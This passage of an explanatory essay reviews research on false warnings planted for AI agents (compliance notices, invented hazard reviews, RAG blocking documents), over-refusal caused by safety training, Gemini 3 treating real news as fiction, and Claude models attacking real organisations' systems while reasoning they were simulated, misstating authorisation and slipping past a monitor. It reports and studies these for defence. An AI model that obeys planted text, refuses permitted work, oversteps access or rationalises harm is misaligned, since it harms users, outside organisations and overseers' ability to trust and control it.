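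There is little public evidence of what operators have done to reduce needless stops. San Francisco's mayor has asked that Waymo prove its cars can keep traffic moving before it deploys them. Waymo replied that it had served several of the city's largest events successfully and would work with city agencies on what it had learned. In May 2026, it suspended all its motorway services after its cars had problems at roadworks.

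Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise police officers and roadworkers, follow spoken instructions and accept more guidance from remote staff. An officer waving a car on could give it the confirmation it needs to ignore a misplaced cone. But the car would have to check who was giving the instruction, or anyone in a high-visibility jacket could direct it.

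## False safety warnings written for AI agents to read

A sentence in a file can be enough to stop a language-model agent, whereas stopping a driverless car requires putting an object near it. Two experiments from November 2026 tested the effect of false warnings on agents. In one, false compliance warnings led agents to abandon legitimate office work, and did so far more often when the agents' instructions put caution first. In the other, planted travel reviews that described invented hazards led agents to recommend the business the reviews promoted. Telling agents to check a warning before acting on it often prevented this, but it can also make them slow to act on a true warning.

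### False warnings that stopped legitimate work

The first experiment adapted a benchmark from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents stop when they should. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated computer environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record, and an agent should complete one and refuse or ask for help with the other.

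Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, took tasks that agents should complete and added a false notice to a document or note they would read along the way. According to the notice, an urgent compliance hold forbade any action. It was labeled as coming from an unverified outside source, and the official records still showed nothing wrong. The right response was to finish the task, after checking the records if necessary.

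A program first checked whether the agent's tools would display the false warning. In 12 of the 63 candidate pairs, the simulated software discarded the added text, which left 51 pairs. Three models attempted the tasks with and without the warning, first under ordinary instructions and then under instructions that prioritized caution. Xiao counted a wrongful refusal when a model completed a task without the warning but not with it.

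| Model | Wrongful refusals: ordinary instructions | Wrongful refusals: caution first | Clean tasks completed: ordinary instructions | Clean tasks completed: caution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

With only 51 tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the cautious instructions clearly made Gemini more likely to fail when a task contained the false warning. Gemini completed 41 of these tasks under ordinary instructions but failed them under the cautious ones, and the reverse never happened. A developer who tested Gemini only on tasks without the false warning would have seen no difference between the two sets of instructions.

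The smaller rise for GPT-5.4 is partly due to how Xiao counted. Under the cautious instructions, this model failed more tasks even without a false warning, and those failures can't count as wrongful refusals. Of the tasks it could complete without the warning, it failed 31 per cent with the warning under ordinary instructions and 58 per cent under cautious ones.

Gemini's low rate under ordinary instructions may not reflect good judgement, because a model that often misses real reasons to stop will probably miss false ones too. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7 per cent of the tasks it should have completed but stopped on only 43.6 per cent of those where it should have stopped, the widest gap among 17 models.

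### What the cautious instructions required

The cautious instructions required the agents to look for any warning, hold or flag before taking a consequential action, and to stop if they found one. An agent that stopped was therefore obeying its operator. The rise in wrongful refusals is good evidence that a badly written precaution can make an agent easy to manipulate, but weaker evidence that the models are paranoid without such instructions.

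An agent instructed to stop at any warning reacts to an anonymous notice as it would to a court order, so the strength of the evidence hardly matters. The investors in Epstein and Schneider's theory, by contrast, take bad news too seriously but still react less to mildly bad news than to very bad news. In one run, DeepSeek's agent noticed that the file's official status was "approved" with no restrictions, but stopped anyway because it treated the notice as authoritative. The agents did not always follow the instructions so literally. In another run, the agent checked two official records, found no restriction and carried on.

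The false warnings also seemed to cause some refusals under ordinary instructions, which didn't tell the models to put caution first. Chance could explain part of this effect, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. If GPT-5.4 failed at random as often as it failed clean tasks, it would complete the clean version and fail the one with the warning in about 10 per cent of pairs. For the other two models, this would happen in 2 to 4 per cent of pairs. That leaves perhaps 6 to 20 per cent of tasks in which the false warning itself seems to have caused the refusal.

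### Alarming words and plain facts

Xiao also tested whether agents respond to the danger itself or to its wording. In seven tasks, the agent should have stopped because lawyers had placed the document under a litigation hold, which protects evidence for a court case. One version announced the hold with emphatic warnings and prohibitions, while the other gave facts such as the case number and the document's place on a list of evidence.

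DeepSeek stopped on all seven tasks when it read the warnings and on none when it read the facts. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95 per cent of runs with the warnings and 48 per cent with the facts, and Gemini in 43 and 14 per cent. One agent read the facts and then emailed the document to every employee, describing it as approved.

A worst-case planner that understood the facts would worry about the hold however someone described it. An agent that responds mainly to alarming language has a different problem, because a liar can stop it with alarming words, while it overlooks a real danger described plainly. But there were just seven tasks, and only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant. The emphatic version also stated what the agent must not do, while the factual version left the agent to infer it. In a second group of tasks, about publishing documents, DeepSeek's difference disappeared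 and Gemini's reversed.

### Checking where a warning came from

Xiao then replaced the cautious instructions with a procedure called Verify-Before-Abstain. Each record carried a label showing how much the agent could trust its source. If a warning came only from an untrusted source, the agent had to check official records, a verification tool or the document itself for support. It was told to stop if it found support or if the content was plainly harmful, and otherwise to continue. Xiao tested this on 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed despite a false warning.

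| Tasks | Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Checking procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Document analysis | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

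The procedure did much better than the cautious instructions, which told agents to stop at every warning, especially in document analysis. It was only modestly better than ordinary instructions, and in the publishing tasks two of the three models did slightly worse with it.

A useful procedure must also let agents act on true warnings. When Xiao changed the official records so that the hold was real, the agents in the document-analysis tasks stopped 93 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 27 per cent when the warning was false, so they could tell the two apart. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 could barely do so. It stopped 69 per cent of the time when the records confirmed the hold and 62 per cent when they did not.

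Forging the trust label without changing the records had little effect on document analysis, because agents also checked the records. In the publishing tasks, it raised Gemini's refusals from 25 to 38 per cent. Someone who can rewrite the official records can still stop the agent, but this takes far more access than adding a note to a file, so the procedure mainly makes manipulation harder. It also relied on labels that Xiao supplied, while a real system would have to identify where each piece of text came from.

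Xiao also checked whether agents that had learned to doubt unverified notices would leak confidential data when one correctly flagged it. In seven publishing tasks, leaks fell from three to two for DeepSeek and from four to one for Gemini, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. These numbers are too small to show whether the procedure weakens or strengthens protection.

### Invented hazards that steered a choice

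A person who plants a false compliance warning gains only if the work stops, but in the second experiment the planter had something to sell. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to recommend businesses in ten kinds of travel service, from surf schools to taxi drivers. For each request, the model read a page of reviews and listings. The researchers had planted a quarter of the reviews.

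The planted reviews read like ordinary customers' accounts and contained no commands to the model. They described a serious danger at the established businesses and recommended a fictitious competitor. To test whether the danger mattered, the researchers put other kinds of review in the same places.

| Planted reviews | Requests on which the model chose the planter's listing |
|---|---|
| Invented hazard | 60.4% |
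| Complaint of unethical conduct | 8.2% |
| Plain praise for the planter's listing | 6.8% |
| None | 0.7% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the complaints were tested on four models and the last two conditions on three. But warnings about hazards worked better than complaints of misconduct on each of the four models, by at least 22.8 percentage points, and in all ten kinds of service. The complaints, which accused a competitor, worked only about as well as plain praise.

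Direct commands to the model worked on 66.0 per cent of requests, slightly more than the hazards did, but they were easier to detect. One program that screens text for such commands let through 54 per cent of them and 100 per cent of the hazard reviews. Another let through 16 per cent of the commands and 78 per cent of the hazard reviews.

A few planted reviews may be enough to manipulate an agent. On a page of 120 reviews, four planted ones succeeded 74 per cent of the time and 32 succeeded 78 per cent, though this test covered only jeep tours and two models. When the agent had to search for its pages first, the success rate ranged from 1 to 57 per cent, depending mostly on how often the search returned a page with planted reviews.

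### Which models fear moved most

Zendel and colleagues also tried two kinds of positive review. One cited an endorsement from an official-sounding body, and the other compared the businesses in detail and found the planter's better. These are the shares of requests on which each kind succeeded:

| Model | Detailed comparison | Endorsement | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 22.5% |
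| Grok 4.3 | 73.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5% | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | 78.9% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.5% | 90.7% | 86.5% |

In theory, a model that plans for the worst case should respond more to bad news than to good news. Of the six models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 did. It was the hardest to steer, and hazard warnings steered it more than twice as often as either kind of positive review. For each of the other five, at least one kind of positive review worked better than hazard warnings. These models seem to have believed detailed reviews of any kind, so fear isn't needed to explain their behaviour.

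Avoiding a business with a reported hazard isn't necessarily paranoid, because even a small rise in the chance of serious harm can justify an easy precaution, as it can when a driverless car stops. The agents' clearer mistake was to trust the people making the accusations. The hazard reviews all recommended the same business, which suggests that someone with a stake in that business wrote them.

The attack also worked on commercial products. Zendel and colleagues put a page of fictitious businesses online and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each kind of attack. With hazard reviews, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's listing every time, Perplexity's Comet did so in 60 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20 per cent. Direct commands always worked on Brave, worked on Edge in 20 per cent of trials and never worked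 on the other two. Since this test compared hazard reviews only with commands, it can't show whether fear mattered more than ordinary persuasion.

### Being made to stop and being made to choose

An agent that stops because of a false warning usually mentions the warning, so its user can check it and overrule it. This delays the user and takes some of their time, though the harm is greater if one notice stops many agents, as it was when many robotaxis stopped at once. By contrast, an agent steered to the wrong business appears to have done its job. It gives the user a recommendation with reasons, so the user has little cause to check it. Zendel and colleagues tested only travel services, but they warn that someone planting false warnings could use the same method to promote a fraudulent service or malicious software.

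The two attacks also call for different fallbacks. If an agent referred every reported hazard to its user, the attacker who planted travel reviews would not get an automatic booking, but the one who planted compliance warnings would get exactly what he wanted. Like the drug company in Beauchêne and colleagues' example, he wants the action that already looks safest. The travel attacker made his own listing look safe by making the others look dangerous.

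### Requiring a second source

Zendel and colleagues then added a corroboration rule to the models' instructions. The models had to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were very similar in wording, timing or story. They could mention an unverified claim but could not rule out a business because of it until they found independent support.

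The test of the rule covered three models and three kinds of service, with 450 answers in all. The planter's success rate fell from 68.4 to 3.6 per cent overall, from 64.7 to 0.7 per cent on Grok 4.3, from 52.7 to 1.3 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 88.0 to 8.7 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The rule changed how the models responded to the hazard without making them overlook it. They still mentioned it in 98.4 per cent of their answers, but they ruled out an established business in only 4.0 per cent, down from 90.9 per cent.

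The experiment used the same planted reviews throughout, so it didn't test a writer who knew about the rule and adapted to it. Such a writer could use more accounts, vary the wording and spread the story over several sites. The extra work this requires offers some protection, but the experiment doesn't show how much work it would take to get around the rule.

Other evidence supports checking claims independently. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models 60 invented cases in which an agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. The models passed on the misleading information in 62 to 98 per cent of cases. This fell to between 3 and 77 per cent with a fact-check, and to between 0 and 32 per cent with a fact-check and a warning about the source. These rates come only from misleading documents, so they don't show how often the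 same checks would lead a model to reject a true one. Checking also takes time and money, so Schlichtkrull suggests that agents choose which claims are worth checking.

### When the lone warning is true

The first person to notice a danger has no one to corroborate their warning. Under Zendel and colleagues' rule, an agent would mention that warning but could still recommend the dangerous business. The researchers acknowledge this problem but did not measure how often it would occur.

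Suppose one tour operator in 100 is dangerous. A dangerous operator has a 20 per cent chance of getting a single warning, and a safe one has a 2 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a single warning raises the probability of danger from 1 to about 9 per cent. If an accident would be 50 times as bad as settling for the next-best operator, the agent should switch without waiting for a second report. But if someone plants false warnings about half of all operators, regardless of danger, a single warning is almost as common for safe operators as for dangerous ones. The probability of danger then stays close to 1 per cent, and the agent should ignore the warning.

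The best rule for acting on a warning depends on how common false warnings are and how disruptive the precaution would be. A single report could be enough to justify a minor step, such as asking the operator for its safety certificate, but a disruptive or irreversible step would need more evidence.

Agents already often fail to stop when they should, and making them doubt warnings could also worsen this problem. Across the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, agents completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59.1 per cent of those where they should have stopped. When agents failed to stop for a reason that came up only during the work, they had seen the problem and carried on anyway in 74 per cent of cases. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

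### Needless refusal and safety training

Neither experiment can show whether safety training makes models overreact to warnings, because Xiao changed only the agents' instructions, and Zendel and colleagues used models as their developers had released them. Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, a related problem that researchers have studied for longer.

XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues first released in 2023, contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. For instance, a model might refuse to say where to shoot a good photo because of the word "shoot". According to Xiao, XSTest attributed such refusals to models reacting to particular words instead of their meaning. OR-Bench, from 2024, found that models that were safer by its measures also tended to refuse more harmless requests. However, it compared finished models, which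 could have differed in many other ways.

Later experiments changed the models' training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's average rate of unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26 to 0.1 per cent, but its refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 2 to 74 per cent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect, in which models refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that looked toxic. It explains that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly. Some of the needless refusals appeared early in training.

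Training can therefore cause needless refusal, but the amount depends heavily on how developers do it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained copies of the same model on the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the responses it learned to give. Most safety data pairs a stock apology with an explanation of the danger. Kim and Kim tried each part alone, and then an explanation that named the requested act. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

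| Responses used in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 2% |
| Explanation naming the requested act | 80% | 4% |

The improvement came with some loss of safety. On a second set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent with the first kind of explanation and 5 per cent with the second. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach a model to rely on superficial cues. Xiao's agents may have had a similar weakness, since they heeded emphatic warnings but overlooked the same danger when it was described plainly.

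Harmless examples also help if they resemble the harmful ones closely enough. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples containing phrases that tended to trigger refusals gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 general ones.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in how OpenAI rewards its models during training. OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplied the two scores to get the reward. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.2 for helpfulness, while a safe general answer might score 1 and 0.8, so the model is rewarded more for giving safe, useful help than for simply refusing. Compared with a similar model trained to refuse, one trained this way was more helpful and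 also safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5.

These studies examine requests from users, not warnings planted in material an agent reads. A direct test would run Kim and Kim's differently trained copies as agents on Xiao's tasks. Zendel and colleagues consider it an open question which stage of training makes models react to reported hazards.

### Documents that block answers

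Planted text had already made models refuse harmless questions two years before these experiments. Many systems search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that adding one document to the collection could make such a system refuse a particular question it would otherwise answer. The method worked on 28 to 73 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the data. Some refusals cited safety, and others cited a lack of information.

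These early documents were easy to defend against. They looked like gibberish, so a filter could usually spot them, and documents built to block one of the six small models studied blocked only 0 to 13 per cent of questions on larger models. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) defended against such attacks by adding many more texts with the correct answer. Three blocking methods from the 2024 paper succeeded on 59 to 87 per cent of questions in one standard dataset before the texts were added, but on only 1 to 5 per cent afterwards, largely because the search then seldom returned the planted documents.

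Newer blocking documents read naturally and rely on invented dangers. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that made an innocent question appear to involve physical harm, social bias or a breach of the rules. They had no access to the systems they were attacking. The documents made GPT-5.2 refuse 69 to 95 per cent of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the dataset, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the 2024 method. Across nine models, the attack still succeeded 62 per cent of the time when a filter screened incoming documents for hidden commands.

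Li and colleagues found that the attack still mostly worked when the model could also see every document containing the correct answer. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 69 to 44 per cent in one dataset but hardly helped in the other two. Many correct documents may therefore keep an agent from seeing a false warning, but they don't reliably outweigh it once the agent has read it.

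Safer models might be easier to block, since blocking documents work by getting a model to refuse and safer models are more willing to do so. Shafran and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 2 7B had the best overall score on a trustworthiness benchmark and was the easiest to block. But they compared only three models on that benchmark, and they found no clear relationship between safety and ease of blocking on other safety benchmarks.

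A model's suspicion of planted text can hurt an innocent party. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) hid an instruction promoting a brand of earbuds in one of 40 documents and asked models to recommend a pair. The instruction raised the share of trials in which GPT-4o-mini put the brand in its top two from 17 to 40 per cent, but lowered it from 54 to 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When Paeng added other promotional language to the same document, Opus never put the brand in its top two, although three other documents about the brand were unchanged. With the suspicious document removed, Opus put the brand in its top two in 28 per cent of trials, more often than with either altered version of the document.

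A company could therefore harm a rival by planting a clumsy advertisement for it. Paeng suspects that safety training makes some models react this way, but the experiment compared finished models from different companies, so it could not isolate the effect of that training. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same general kind of safety training as Opus, yet the hidden instruction barely changed its recommendation rate, which went from 14 to 12 per cent.

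## AI models that doubted their surroundings were real

Claude Opus 4.6 distrusted a single document in the earbuds case, but other models have doubted the date, the news and the internet itself. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro treated current events as fiction. In 2026, Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests, and two of them explained away signs that those systems were real. In both episodes, a model held on to a sceptical scenario despite good evidence against it. This resembles the paranoia that critics expect from worst-case planning, but the Claude models treated the scenario as a reason to carry on, when a worst-case planner would have stopped.

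### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it articles and pictures from 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it, called the evidence AI-generated and listed the supposed giveaways. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised.

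Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with outdated instructions, but users saw the same doubts after the release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects several reports. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit her work. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because it took the date in its instructions to be in the future and partly because it did not believe GPT-5 existed. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

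Blair also reported that Gemini often gave a chance of more than 99 per cent that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10 and 65 per cent. Another user saw it doubt the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions, sometimes even after a web search. These reports show that the behaviour was easy to find, but none measured how common it was. Asking a model whether it is in a test may also make it more suspicious.

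Google had seen related behaviour before the release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes test transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that its environment was artificial. During training, contradictory or impossible tasks sometimes led to emotional outbursts. In one, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Google looked for cases where the model had deliberately done badly because it suspected a test, and found none.

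Gemini 3 Pro still showed doubts about the date in February 2026. When a user asked who led the US Department of War, it answered correctly, but its reasoning had treated the news reports as satire or an alternate reality. On other questions, it suspected it was being tested on how it handled imaginary futures. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of effort on the hypothetical. There is too little public evidence on later Gemini models to tell whether Google has fixed this.

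### Was Gemini planning for the worst?

The missing search tool explains why Karpathy's model couldn't check the date, but not why other users' models doubted search results. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini so heavily on tests that it came to expect them everywhere. If that expectation also raised its scores, Google would have had little reason to remove it. Another guess, from some users, is that training the model to resist planted instructions may have made it wary of anything surprising.

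Developers release a model after they finish training it, so every real conversation takes place later than the training data. A model in real use should therefore expect unfamiliar dates and news, yet Gemini counted them as signs of fiction. It could also dismiss any article as fake, much as the agent with a dogmatic prior never sees anything that conflicts with its belief in hell.

Some of Gemini's caution was defensible. A model that accepts whatever a user uploads as true is easy to fool with planted evidence, as the false warnings written for AI agents showed. In Karpathy's case, Gemini reversed its position when it could check for itself, which is roughly what a corroboration rule requires.

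Worst-case planning would not have led to this behaviour. A worst-case planner editing a newsletter would see that treating real news as fiction may let errors through or mislead its user, while treating fiction as real loses almost nothing. It would therefore work as though the date were right. Gemini also took no precautions against being deceived when it edited Blair's newsletter. It did the job as asked and gave up little except time, so its strange belief had little effect on what it did.

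### Anthropic's first account of the Claude incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

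Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the calendar said 2026, which was the same mistake that Gemini had made.
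- An unreleased research model treated the systems it found as part of the exercise for most of the run. It later recognised that one belonged to a real company, and stopped.

Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. In its view, the models had been misinformed and believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic also saw a possible sign of progress, because only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

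### The September correction

In September 2026 Anthropic revised this account. It had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it has not yet studied as closely. It also admitted that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what they wrote. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

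To look for bias, the researchers took the evidence each model had seen during its incident and showed it, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model.

| Model | Evidence read as real when shown alone | Evidence read as real during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was investigating whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 hardly investigated this, and its reasoning did not address the question after 27 per cent of its actions.

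Part of the gap also came from a difference in evidence. The research model had read instructions saying that everything was a simulation, and the fresh copies had not. The statement was false, but it was still evidence, and a fair reasoner would have given it some weight. A perfect copy of the internet would also explain every real-looking certificate and website, just as a perfect forgery explains a whole log. But hardly anyone could build such a copy, or would bother to for one exercise, which counts against that hypothesis. The research model nevertheless spent about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on the question and concluded that it was inside such a copy. When the researchers replayed this period, it reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

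### Changing the evidence and watching what happened

Stronger evidence of a problem came from resampling. The researchers went back to the point in the transcript where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful code, added signs that the internet was real to what it had just seen, and let it continue many times. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Its stated belief therefore seems to have had little influence on its actions.

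When a line of output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the code by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated one. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch made it stop in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because of what it was already doing.

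The researchers also interrupted the transcript to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. It said yes in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the code. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question said that its operators would not see the reply, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it did not write down, but these tools sometimes produce false descriptions.

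The other two models went wrong in different ways. The research model had been more willing to investigate, and it always admitted at least some bias when the researchers questioned it. Its decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, turned out to be partly luck. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always did so when they added a statement to its reasoning that the target was real.

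Opus 4.7 had little doubt that its target was real, so further signs of reality made no difference. Its mistake was about permission. In the unedited replays, it acted against the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. When the researchers asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75 per cent of answers. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that no one had.

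### Newer models and possible causes

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were lower still, at 21 and 22 per cent, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady trend.

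The newer models did severe harm only in runs where they had described their surroundings as simulated. They were right, which makes the result hard to interpret. The program running the exercise was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models would behave badly in ordinary work.

Anthropic found no single cause. Many of its training tasks use mock websites, where models are right to suspect a simulation. This may have taught them to assume one whenever they are unsure. Blair made a similar guess about Gemini. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. This became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it.

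Anthropic had also left out some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while a version trained with more tasks designed to teach good conduct averaged 2.8.

### Convenient doubts and fearful ones

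This behaviour was far from worst-case planning, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the systems in front of it are real. Finishing the task is worth 1, and attacking a real system does harm of 100. Carrying on has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 100, or −19, and a worst outcome of −99, while stopping is worth 0. An expected-utility planner and a worst-case planner would both stop. With these values, an expected-utility planner would carry on only if it thought the chance that the systems were real was below 1 per cent.

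When researchers asked Mythos 5 in one replay how likely it was that its target was real, it said 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5 per cent "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. It had received no new evidence in between, only a question that made the higher figure awkward. It also pointed out that its next step, opening an account, was not itself the harmful one. In other replays where it had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to the same challenge by claiming certainty 56 per cent of the time and by stopping or limiting its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

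An agent can therefore give a sceptical scenario too much weight for opposite reasons. A fearful agent does so because it would lose a great deal if the scenario were true, whereas the Claude models seem to have done so because the scenario let them finish their task. In an experiment that supports this reading, the researchers gave the research model a way to end the exercise without penalty, so it had less need to believe it was in a simulation. It always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone.

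Pessimism would correct a convenient doubt only if the agent cares about harm to outsiders. A planner that values nothing but the flag would choose whichever plan finds it in both the real world and a simulated one. Mythos 5 reasoned like this in five places, noting that its next step would work either way, but none of those steps was itself harmful.

The agent must also be unable to reason its way out of considering the frightening hypothesis. Suppose an agent follows Cohen and Hutter's planning rule, with β at 0.97 and no mentor, and has just two hypotheses, "real" and "simulated". If it gives "real" a 5 per cent probability, it includes that hypothesis in its planning and stops. If biased reasoning lowers the figure to 2 per cent, "simulated" alone covers 98 per cent of its belief, which exceeds β, so the agent drops "real" and carries on. An expected-utility planner would still stop at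 2 per cent. A designer could prevent this failure by setting a minimum probability for "real" that the agent's own reasoning can't reduce.

An agent that always assumed at least a 5 per cent chance that its surroundings were real would refuse every security exercise with stakes like these, including the properly sealed ones. To avoid this, it would need an easy way to check whether a target was permitted, such as a list or a person to ask. None of the instructions in the Claude incidents specified which systems were permitted targets.

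A model's convenient doubts can also mislead its supervisors. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the written argument that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### How often models mistake real use for a test

Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in less than 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, compared with 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions. In the destructive-action test, Claude never put the suspicion into words. These figures are rough because the tool's output can include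 made-up details.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI paper, compares how often models suspected they were in a test during real use and during evaluations. For some evaluations, the models wrote new replies to real conversations. They suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests.

These measurements suggest that Gemini's near-certainty was unusual, at least for conversations. Long tasks where an agent works alone, and anything that resembles an exercise, may be different. Even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 50,000 mistaken suspicions in ten million conversations.

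### Should models always suspect a test?

Some people would welcome more suspicion. A model that can't rule out a test has a reason to behave well all the time. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that reducing models' awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, while increasing it made such behaviour rarer. Ivanov designs tests meant to be indistinguishable from real use, so that the results are a good guide to how models behave elsewhere. If models then suspect tests during real use, he considers that "an acceptable byproduct".

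Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks this kind of paranoia plausibly caused some of Gemini's invented facts, confusion and misbehaviour in everyday use, and he expects nothing good to come of it.

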